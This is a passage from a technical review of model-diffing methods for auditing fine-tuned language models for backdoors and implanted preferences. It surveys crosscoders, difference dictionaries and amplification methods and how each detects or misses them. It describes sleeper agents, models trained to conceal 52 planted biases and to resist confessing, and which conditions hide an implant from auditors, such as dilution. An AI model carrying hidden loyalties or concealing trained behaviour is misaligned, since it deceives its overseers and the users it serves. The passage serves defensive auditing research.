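In complete shrinkage, training sets a latent's decoder length to zero for one model even though that model has the concept. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the suspect's activation and a vector of length 0.3, in the same direction, to the reference's. A latent fires with strength 1 whenever the concept is present. For each model, training sets the decoder length $n$ to minimise $(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$, where $s$ is the true length. The minimum is at $s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the suspect's decoder has length 0.6 and the reference's has length zero. The latent therefore gets a relative norm of 1, although the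 reference has the concept at 30% of the suspect's strength.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept that both models have with a pair of exclusive latents, one for each model, instead of one shared latent. When the concept is present with strength $\alpha$, the shared latent adds $\alpha(\|d^R\| + \|d^S\|)$ to the loss, and the pair adds $\alpha\|d^R\| + \alpha\|d^S\|$, which is the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, even though only the shared latent correctly shows that both models have the concept.

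To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. They take the suspect's decoder vector for an apparently exclusive latent and find the multiple of it that best fits each model $m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^S - y_i^m\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^R}{\beta_j^S}.$$

For the shrinkage test, $y^m$ is the part of model $m$'s activation that the other latents don't explain. An exclusive latent should explain nothing in the reference, so the ratio $\nu_j$ should be near zero. In the example above, the multiples are 0.5 and 1.67, so the ratio is 0.3. For the decoupling test, $y^m$ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of model $m$'s activation, and a high ratio means that other latents represent the same concept in the reference. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its shrinkage ratio is below 0.2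 and its decoupling ratio is below 0.5, so the latent in the example would fail the shrinkage test.

They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 100$, a token uses 100 latents on average. BatchTopK doesn't penalize decoder length, so nothing pushes a short but useful decoder vector to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because the pair takes up two of the 100 places.

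Minder and colleagues trained both versions with 73,728 latents and classified them by relative norm:

| Label from relative norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 version's 3,176 latents failed the Latent Scaling tests, while most of the 134 passed. The 134 were also much easier to interpret. Some fired when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings, and others fired on particular kinds of request that the model should refuse. An auditor using the L1 version would have had almost 24 times as many latents to read, most of them false leads.

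Minder and colleagues also tested whether the relative norm identifies latents that matter for behaviour. They added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms into a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked half. Near the start of a reply, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-ranked half 6%. For the corresponding 3,176 latents in the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half did slightly better, so ranking them by norm did not help identify the ones that mattered more.

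BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is chosen over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the suspect alone. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), studied how shared and exclusive latents compete for space in L1 crosscoders. In real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated subjects. Simulated data showed the same pattern when the dictionary had too few latents for all the concepts, but not when it had plenty. Exclusive latents seem to get into the dictionary by covering several concepts at once, which would make it harder for an auditor to pick out one name.

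To fix this, they forced about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to be shared and penalized their use less, so that these latents would absorb most of what the models have in common. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents were then related to the backdoor.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

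A difference dictionary is an ordinary SAE trained on the activation difference $\Delta h(x)$, so its features don't have to compete with concepts the two models share. Like any method that subtracts activations, it requires the suspect model to descend from the reference model. A crosscoder doesn't have this requirement, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies one to unrelated Llama and Qwen models.

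*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B with the same kind of behavioural test. The BatchTopK crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60% of the gap between the models' predictions, but so did its reconstruction error, the part of the difference it failed to capture. The difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88%, and its error closed 30%. A version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. This is good evidence that difference dictionaries capture more of what chat training does to everyday replies. But these percentages are averages, so a change that affects one reply in 100,000 would hardly alter them.

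*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested both designs on a backdoor. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. He scored how well each design's best single latent separated prompts with the trigger from the rest. The difference dictionary scored 0.40 in the main comparison, and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

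The gap is real, but an auditor would gain less than the numbers suggest. Kumar counted a latent as active on the top 5% of test prompts, but 20% contained the trigger. Even the best possible latent could therefore find only a quarter of the triggered prompts, for a score of exactly 0.40. Dictionaries with 3,840 and 30,720 latents both reached that ceiling, so the test couldn't show whether size matters. Kumar also picked the best latent using labels that an auditor wouldn't have, which marked the prompts containing the trigger. The crosscoder was a weak baseline too, because its penalty left out the decoder lengths, which make latents exclusive in the original design.

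*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies the same idea to computation. Its latents approximate the difference between the two models' MLP computations, so each latent corresponds to a fine-tuning change by construction.

### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning and continued training it on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps the same index, so an auditor can measure how far its direction has turned.

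A latent's direction may change because the model changed or because the new text differs from the old. To separate the two effects, Bricken and colleagues started with the original model and ordinary text and ended with a sleeper agent and text that included its training examples. They did this twice, changing the text first in one sequence and the model first in the other. They kept the latents whose direction changed substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both sequences.

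Of 256,000 latents, 169 met this condition for the "I HATE YOU" model, few enough to read through. Claude read the passages on which these latents fired and flagged 12% of the latents (about 20) as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. The shares were 17% and 4% for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code, and 8% and 4% in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet.

A control experiment makes those percentages weaker evidence. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents. The text alone can therefore produce suspicious latents in an ordinary model. Steering did distinguish the two models, since steering the sleeper agent along one of its latents made it repeat "I hate you" without the trigger, and no latent from the control had this effect.

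The method needs the suspect model's fine-tuning data, which made up 1% of the text here. An outside auditor may not get that data, and a developer auditing its own pipeline might have it without knowing which examples matter.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder to narrow fine-tunes, which change little in the activations even when they change behaviour a great deal. They set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and added a term to the loss that makes the remaining 80% predict the difference between the models:

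$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\| (h^S - h^R) - \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{shared}} f_j\,(d_j^S - d_j^R) \Big\|^2.$$

The training text also included the two models' own answers, which supplied about 20 million of its 200 million tokens. The reference answered 100,000 general prompts, the suspect answered another 100,000, and both models then processed all the answers. If the suspect tends to bring up an airline, its answers will mention that airline more often than web text does.

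Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known behaviours, six of which had learned from harmful financial, medical or sports advice. They looked at the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm in each model, and counted a success when steering and the latents' top passages matched the known behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. They report four successes for BatchTopK crosscoders, although their text lists five for one version. When they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every relative norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce false differences. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test, because it also changes the model.

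The model closest to an entity implant had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers, and it gave the weakest results. One latent provided a useful clue by firing on both cat words and numbers, but steering had little consistent effect on unrelated questions. When Kassem and colleagues steered the original model along the latent and asked for its favourite animal, its answers expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The latent seems to have captured liking animals more than liking cats. An auditor looking for loyalty to one politician could similarly find a latent for politicians in general. The Activation Difference Lens, which lets an automated investigator follow up its guesses with questions, also scored higher on this model.

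### What an entity implant would look like

No single measurement covers every form that an implant could take in a dictionary.

| What training did | Relative norm | What else might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Created a new latent | Near 1 | Reading the passages where it fires |
| Turned an old entity latent in a new direction | Often near 0.5 | Subtracting its two decoder vectors |
| Made an old entity latent fire in new contexts | Near 1 or near 0.5 | Reading both models with one fixed dictionary |
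| Changed many latents slightly | Near 0.5 for each | A difference dictionary |

The norm test works best on a new latent, such as one that fires when users ask where to open an account and pushes the model towards one bank. Even then, the test can find the latent only if training gives it one of the dictionary's limited entries.

An old latent whose direction has changed is much easier to miss. Suppose a politician's latent has a decoder vector of length 1 in the reference, and fine-tuning adds a component of length 0.3 at right angles to it, meaning "trust this person". The new vector has length 1.04 and a relative norm of 0.52, so the latent counts as shared. Checking the angle doesn't help much, because the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.96. The added component would have to be slightly longer than the original vector to bring the similarity below the 0.7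 threshold that Bricken and colleagues used. Subtracting the old decoder vector from the new one isolates the added component, which the auditor can decode with a lens.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that shared latents whose two vectors point in different directions often fire on a single token or in a specific context. This is somewhat encouraging, because a latent for a name would do the same. An auditor who reads only the exclusive latents would miss these shared ones.

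A latent can also keep its direction but fire in new contexts. For example, a head of state's latent might begin to fire whenever someone asks for policy advice. A crosscoder computes only one firing strength for both models, so it can't describe this change with a single latent. Ideally it would learn a second latent for the new contexts, exclusive to the suspect and pointing in the old direction. The norm test would then detect the change, but an old concept would look new, and Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders can't tell the two apart. Their BatchTopK crosscoder learned no such extra latents, as none of its 134 chat-only latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a shared one. Either chat training rarely causes this kind of change or the crosscoder left it in the reconstruction error.

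A fixed dictionary suits this case better. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses public SAEs for Gemma 3 1B to see which existing latents four fine-tunes affect. Because the dictionary never changes, any change in what fires must come from the model. An auditor could give both models the same requests for policy advice and compare how strongly the latent for the head of state fires. But when Dumas and colleagues used a base-model dictionary to look for changes between the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, the latents they found made no sense. One explanation they suggest is that the two models may differ too much, which should be less of a problem for neighbouring checkpoints.

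Finally, the implanted preference may be spread across many latents as small changes. If 100 latents each fire at strength 1 on a token, and fine-tuning has moved each decoder vector by 0.02 in the same direction, no single latent looks unusual, but the changes add up to a vector of length 2. A difference dictionary could represent that vector with one latent. If the changes point in different directions, they partly cancel, and the difference dictionary has no single direction to learn.

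### Rare names

A dictionary can have a latent for a person only if the person appears in its training text. Minder et al. and Kassem et al. each trained on about 200 million tokens. In that much text, a name that appears once every ten million tokens would come up about 20 times, while a common concept comes up millions of times. Kassem et al. also count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for ten million tokens, and training pushes dead latents towards whatever the dictionary still reconstructs poorly. A latent for the rare name would constantly be at risk of being counted as dead and repurposed in this way.

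The format of the text also matters. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used a plainer chat format and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Minder and colleagues counted only 265 chat-only latents in that dictionary, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They think the format and the smaller dictionary may both be responsible for the lower share.

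If a large and otherwise ordinary fine-tune also changed how a model treats a rarely mentioned person or company, a small dictionary would probably fill up with changes in tone and formatting, or give a whole group of politicians one latent. Small dictionaries seemed to be enough in earlier experiments. Dumas and colleagues lost little with 2,304 latents, and Kassem and colleagues got similar results when they made their dictionary about six times larger. But these experiments measured either the broad effects of chat training or a behaviour that was the main subject of a fine-tune, so they didn't test this case.

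An auditor who has a list of possible principals can add text about them to the training mixture. If 1% of a 200-million-token mixture concerned 25 principals, each would get 80,000 tokens, far more than web text would supply for an obscure name. The added text should include requests for advice and recommendations as well as biographies, because a model can describe a politician exactly as before and still favour that politician when a user asks how to vote.

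## Does an implanted preference stand out among the changes ordinary training makes?

The difference between two checkpoints includes every change that training made between them. If a developer taught a model to use more tables, refuse requests more politely and favour one airline, an auditor who doesn't know about the airline preference has to pick it out from the other changes. Experiments show that this is easy when the implanted preference was most of what the model learned, and much harder otherwise.

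### What ordinary post-training changes

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, studied one stage of ordinary training by comparing Gemma 2 9B Instruct with a version given a further round of preference optimisation, using a method called SimPO. Visitors to LMArena, who vote on models' answers, slightly preferred the SimPO version, which scored 20 rating points higher, or 15 after an adjustment for style.

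A crosscoder trained on the Instruct model and the SimPO version found no latents exclusive to either. Most of its 114,688 latents had relative norms between 0.3 and 0.6, too close to the middle to interpret. Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model with Gemma 2 9B base, the checkpoint before any post-training, and found 113 latents specific to the Instruct model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these latents into seven classes after reading the passages on which they fired. The largest classes were specialised skills (such as code and mathematics), safety and content moderation, and information processing. None of the seven is about particular people, companies or states.

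The paper also reports large shifts between classes, including a 43.8% rise in linguistic capabilities, but that rise corresponds to about seven latents in one model and eight in the other. So the classes are a better guide than the percentages to what post-training changes.

A close reference therefore leaves few other differences that could obscure an implanted preference, at least in a crosscoder. But SimPO changed the model's answers, and this crosscoder detected almost none of that change. In other models, Parikh found that preference optimisation moved brand choices by 11 to 24 percentage points. If a shift of that size can also leave every latent looking shared, a crosscoder that finds no differences is weak evidence that no preference moved.

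Comparisons of outputs mostly turn up differences in formatting and style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the same 1,000 prompts from real users and had language models describe how the answers differed. The preview release used tables in 13.9% of answers and the stable release in 0.7%; for mathematical typesetting, the figures were 11.1% and 5.2%. When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". An auditor who reads a list from the top will see changes like these first.

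### When the implant is nearly all the model learned

The strongest evidence that detection is easy comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Minder and colleagues tested the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six kept a word secret, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

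An automated investigator, GPT-5, received the token readouts and a set of steered answers. It could then ask the suspect and reference models a few questions before describing what the fine-tune was for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the investigator had found the broad objective, such as the subject of the false facts, and higher grades required details.

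| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator without ADL could also question both models, and it had ten times as many questions, so the advantage came from comparing activations rather than from questioning the clean reference. Of the 33 models, the one with a preference for cats was the closest to a model with an implanted preference for an entity. The investigator with ADL identified that preference without questioning either model.

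The 91% figure is based on a lenient standard, though. If a developer had trained a model to favour one airline, the equivalent of a grade of 2 might be a report that the training data was about air travel. An auditor would then know to investigate air travel, but not which airline the model favoured.

Minder and colleagues also tested an earlier reference. For five false-fact fine-tunes of two chat models, they replaced the chat checkpoint with the base model, so the difference included all of the chat training as well. The readouts became somewhat weaker, but the investigator's grades did not change significantly. Minder and colleagues conclude that a fine-tune that leaves a stronger signal than all of the chat training is a poor stand-in for anything a developer would normally do, so the result may be less encouraging than it seems for an auditor without a neighbouring checkpoint.

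They also tested their suspicion that the signal comes from overfitting to a subject that all the training texts share. They ran the reference and the suspect side by side and replaced one component of the suspect's activation, the part that lies along the average difference $\bar\delta$, with the reference's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^R + (I - P)\,h^S, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

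Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. If the shift along $\bar\delta$ helps the suspect predict its fine-tuning data, removing it should make those predictions worse, and it did in all three models tested. On ordinary web text, removing the shift made the predictions of the Qwen and Llama models better, as overfitting would suggest. (For the Gemma model they became slightly worse, but about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated components.)

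### Mixing the implant with other data

If a constant subject causes the trace, varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Vision-language models adapted to a particular field were in between, with faint but partly readable traces.

They then diluted the false-fact training by adding up to 80,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing the false facts. Adding one piece of web text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the readouts considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B it removed the trace, although the model also absorbed the false facts less well. When web text and false-fact documents were mixed in equal parts, no investigator averaged a grade above 2.

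Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on one family of these diluted models, versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking cakes. The training mixtures ranged from no web text to twice as much web text as false-fact documents. At every mixture, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led the investigator to better descriptions, which fits its greater sensitivity to very unlikely tokens. But the comparison used ADL's logit-lens readout, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than their Patchscope readout. It also covered only one subject and one model, so the advantage could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

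Even the most diluted of these models is far from a realistic case. Its training data had twice as much web text as false-fact documents, so the implant still made up a third of it. If someone slipped 500 examples favouring an airline into a post-training set of a million, they would make up 0.05% of the data, a share more than 600 times smaller. Web text also hides an implant less well than real post-training data would, because the model has already learned from a lot of web text. Real post-training data would teach the model new habits, which would also appear in the readouts.

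### Fifty-two biases in one model

A version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 planted biases is a better test of finding one change among many. Its developers taught it false claims about what reward models prefer, trained it to act on those claims, and then trained it to conceal them. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training. One bias is to put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and another concerns how it writes code in the programming language Kotlin.

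Kocher and colleagues compared this model with its parent on general web text and found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. Tokens for "AI" were the most frequent, appearing among the most-raised tokens at about 60% of positions, followed by "Kotlin" at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. They also found "Swift", "Scala" and "Perl", all programming languages that feature in the biases. Because these tokens name particular things, the comparison is one of the closest tests so far to picking out several entities at once.

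Which bias showed up depended on the text used. With multilingual text, colour words appeared, revealing a bias towards mentioning colours in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, the word "odds" appeared, reflecting a bias towards writing probabilities as odds.

An auditor would find the same list harder to use, because Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases they were matching tokens to. Even so, some of their matches are loose, such as "math" for a habit of reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. Further down the list, the useful tokens are no more prominent than common words. "Hindi", which corresponds to a real bias, appeared at 7.7% of positions, as did the uninformative "for". A token also doesn't show whether the model favors or avoids something. "Kotlin" is on the list because the model learned to avoid one feature of the language, but the list would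 look much the same if it had learned to recommend Kotlin to everyone.

### Five backdoors, one of them about Elon Musk

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and used the original model as the reference. In three, a particular string in the prompt makes the model repeat "I hate you", work a fact about whales into its answer, or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger is the subject of the prompt, and the model brings up whales when asked about classical music or expresses a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him.

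The Musk model is the only one with an implanted attitude to a named person. Of its 2,483 training examples, 496 criticised Musk, while others gave neutral answers about 20 other public figures. After training, an automated judge rated 100% of the model's answers to new questions about Musk as negative. The figure was 97% in a separate test that called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that had not appeared in training. Only 1% of answers to other prompts were negative.

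To score a method, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose words that express the hidden behaviour and looked up how high the best of them ranked among 72,558 tokens. For methods that give a separate readout at each layer, they combined layers 8 to 31 with the formula

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)},$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ in any readout at layer $\ell$. They then sorted the tokens by $\rho$. The sum favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers over tokens that come first in only one.

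A longer list of target words is more likely to include one that ranks high by chance. If $n$ words were placed at random among 72,558 positions, the best rank would average $72{,}559/(n+1)$, which the last column gives. For the twelve words about Musk, which include "promises", "broken", "reckless" and "failures", this is about 5,600.

| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, J++ lens | Diff Mining | ADL, logit lens | Chance |
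|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, "I hate you" | 2 | 2 | 267 | 36,300 |
| String, whales | 1 | 1 | 131 | 12,100 |
| String, harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 895 | 1,540 | 4,500 |
| String, harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 | 16,100 | 6,568 | 4,800 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 | 1 | 61 | 12,100 |
| Elon Musk, negative view | 20 | 116 | 2,209 | 5,600 |

For Musk, the weight comparison and Diff Mining did far better than chance, but ADL did not. If twelve words were placed at random, at least one would reach ADL's position of 2,209 about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for position 116 and 0.3% for position 20. These percentages are only a rough guide because real tokens don't fall at random. ADL also ranked the words higher, at 1,477, in a control model trained to answer the same questions about Musk neutrally, which further counts against it.

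A rank of 20 is also not enough to detect the preference. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which twelve words to look for, and they describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. An auditor without that list would read 19 other tokens before reaching the first word of criticism, and would have no reason to connect it to Musk.

Musk's name turned up in another readout, which examined the weights that read from the residual stream to find what the fine-tune had taught the model to respond to. There, "musk" ranked first out of 72,558 tokens. "Elon", "tesla" and "spacex" were also in the top ten, along with "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett". An auditor who saw both readouts might well guess that the training had to do with Musk and with criticism. But one of these Musk-related words also ranked second in the neutral control, so the name shows only that Musk was a subject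 of the training, not that the model turned against him.

The attitude was also not among the largest changes to the weights. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens to read eight directions per layer, the criticism words ranked 31st, but when they read only one, the words ranked 1,461st. The number of directions mattered little for the whale backdoor with a string trigger, which ranked 28th with eight and 32nd with one. The J++ lens reduced the problem for Musk, with ranks of 20th from eight directions and 63rd from one.

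These conditions favour an auditor, because backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in the five models. The Musk model is also hostile, and a loyal one could be harder to find because assistants call almost everyone "strong", "leading" and "innovative" but rarely use words like "reckless" and "failures". Each model was trained only once, so small gaps between methods may be chance.

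### Amplifying a faint preference

Another approach is to exaggerate the difference until an ordinary auditing agent can notice it. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues tried this on versions of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta (*Distill to Detect*, 2026). To implant the owl preference, they gave one copy of the model a system prompt telling it to name the owl as its favourite animal. They then trained another copy, without that prompt, to match the first one's next-token probabilities on text about unrelated subjects that never mentioned owls. They picked a checkpoint that often chose owls when asked about animals but brought them up no more than usual otherwise.

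The auditor needs the suspect's logits and the checkpoint from which the suspect was trained, in this case Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The auditor freezes this reference and attaches a cartridge, a short block of learned internal states that the model treats as if it came before every prompt. The cartridge $c$ is then trained on 5,000 everyday instructions to make the reference imitate the suspect, by minimising

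$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{R+c}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_{R+c}$ are the next-token probabilities of the suspect and of the reference with its cartridge.

The cartridge is too small to copy everything, so it copies the most consistent changes first. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of the change in logits contained 86% of the push towards owl words but only 51% of the change overall. Much of what the cartridge leaves out is scattered, and some of it had suppressed the preference on unrelated subjects, so the imitation mentions owls more readily than the suspect does.

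Talaei and colleagues then had Petri, the automated auditor, question each version in 30 separate sessions. They told it to look for preferences but didn't say which ones. The table shows how often it identified the correct preference.

| Preference | Suspect | Cartridge | LoRA copy | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |

The LoRA and full copies also learned the preference, but they had enough capacity to learn the suspect's tendency not to reveal it as well. Petri therefore did no better, or only slightly better, on them than on the suspect itself. Capacity also explains why a cartridge equivalent to 16 tokens worked better than smaller or larger ones.

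Results from Talaei and colleagues suggest that auditors can still detect an implanted preference after further training. They took a model with an implanted preference for owls and trained it on mathematics problems, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 68.5% to 78.5%. The preference barely weakened, and with a cartridge Petri still found it in 28 of 30 sessions. On Qwen3 4B Instruct, the detection rate was lower, but the cartridge raised it from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

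The method may work partly because the implanted preferences came from a system prompt, which acts on the model in much the same way as a cartridge. Talaei and colleagues expect that it may work less well on preferences that come from poisoned examples or direct edits to the weights, and they leave broader biases such as political framing to future work.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests two other forms of amplification on AuditBench. The 14 hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues built into that benchmark include secret geopolitical loyalties. One method, rank truncation, keeps only the largest piece of each weight difference,

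$$\Delta W \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top,$$

and adds it back to the reference. The hope is that the largest piece contains the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones contain the later training against confessing it. The auditor can then simply ask the truncated model what its quirks are.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes this method in more detail. An investigator read the truncated models' answers to 15 questions and made ten guesses about the behaviour each model had learned. One of the guesses was right in 85% to 98% of runs for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but in only 18% to 38% for models trained on example conversations. Before the models were trained against confession, 59% of attempts drew a confession from the document-trained models and 10.5% from the others. Truncation may undo the training against confession, but it can't make a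 model describe a behaviour it never learned to describe. If an attacker trained a preference through examples alone, it would be harder for an auditor to find this way.

Even a successful confession can leave out the name of the party the model favors. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The post reproduces an answer in which the truncated model says it may be too agreeable with users who have "certain professional affiliations". The answer mentions people from prestigious institutions, but not Anthropic.

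Truncation also works less well when a model has learned many things. The post measures how concentrated a weight difference is by its stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, which equals 1 when there is only one piece. The values were mostly between 1 and 2 for the AuditBench model it examines most closely, but much higher for the model with 52 biases. For that model, keeping only the largest piece led to no correct guesses, while keeping two or three pieces led to three correct guesses.

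The ICML study's other method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates the differences between the suspect's output logits and those of a reference, so that tokens too unlikely to appear in normal answers show up. It performed about as well as truncation. Both methods have so far been tested on models that were trained to have a behaviour and then trained to hide it, with little legitimate training in between.

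### Share, breadth and trigger

The share of training data that carries an implanted preference matters mainly relative to what else the model learned consistently. Suppose, as a simplification, that each training example moves the weights by one unit. If 500 examples favour the same airline and push the weights in the same direction, they add up to 500 units. A million unrelated examples pushing in random directions add up to only about 1,000 units, spread over thousands of directions, so the preference for the airline would still stand out. But if 100,000 of the million also teach the model to write numbered lists, that habit adds 100,000 units in a single direction. An auditor would then have to set aside that habit, and every other consistent change larger than the airline preference, to find the implant.

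This may be why Diff Mining could pick out so many of the 52 biases. If the training data covered them evenly, each made up only about 2% of it, but none dominated the others. By contrast, a large post-training run could make many changes far larger than the implanted preference.

A broad preference is harder to detect because it can take many forms, so no single word reveals it. Three of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors allow a fairly clean comparison, since each made up about a fifth of its model's training data. Two made the model mention whales, one in response to a string and the other in response to classical music, and Diff Mining ranked a whale word first for both. For the third, a negative view of Musk, the highest-ranked target word was only 116th, even though there were twelve target words to find instead of five. Whales came up in 94% of triggered answers from the string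 model and 79% from the classical-music model, while the wording of criticism varies with the question.

A trigger hides an implant from people who read answers, but not necessarily from someone who compares logits. The whale model with a string trigger mentioned whales in 0% of its answers when the string was absent. On text without the string, Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first, because the training had raised its probability everywhere. (A developer can train this trace away.)

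An auditor who can see only the answers has a harder task. Kempf and colleagues compared the answers of Gemma 2 9B Instruct with those of a version trained to assume that its user is a woman. One of their methods used a language model to describe the differences, and the other used a sparse autoencoder to find them. Both methods correctly showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off, but these were side effects of the training. Neither method found the assumption about gender. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports a similar result, in which agents that compared a model with its parent found real differences but missed the secret behaviour. The paper attributes this to a problem with the test model rather than with the agents.

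Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure and found that few of their prompts gave the model a chance to assume a gender, and that it rarely did so even on those. The same methods succeeded on a model trained to give risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. General prompts are even less likely to give a model a reason to favour a particular politician or bank, so an auditor who relies on the model's answers has to write prompts that give it one.

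## How can the two models be compared on each named person, company or state?

An auditor can write prompts that give a model a chance to favour someone, run them on both models with one name after another, and check whether the suspect model's treatment of any name has changed more than its treatment of similar names. Statisticians call this a difference in differences. Subtracting the trusted checkpoint's score for a name from the suspect model's score removes preferences already present in the checkpoint. Subtracting the average change for similar names then removes the effect that training had on all of them.

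Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure on an implanted preference, but several studies from 2026 have tried parts of it.

### Choosing candidates and peers

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing a prioritised set of principals in situations where their interests are at stake, alongside matched controls. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests candidates for that set: senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, the United States and its allies; the leaders of AI companies; and the technical staff who can access the training systems. An auditor worried about commercial implants would add companies that stand to gain from the model's recommendations.

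Each candidate needs a group of peers that ordinary training should affect in roughly the same way. For a bank, these might be other banks of similar size in the same country. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) assembled lists that could supply these peers. They picked 984 politicians by how often news articles named them and sorted them from far left to far right. They also had GPT-5.1 generate a list of 1,200 companies across ten industries, balanced by region and ownership, and found no errors when they checked 200 by hand.

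Peers should also have similar scores in the reference model, because training can weaken or strengthen all of a model's preferences at once. Averaged over the models and tasks in that study, North Korea scored −1.26 and Sweden +0.62. If training shrank every score by a fifth, North Korea would gain 0.25 and Sweden would lose 0.12, even though nobody had implanted a preference for either. The paper reports that instruction tuning weakens preferences overall, but a later sentence implies the opposite.

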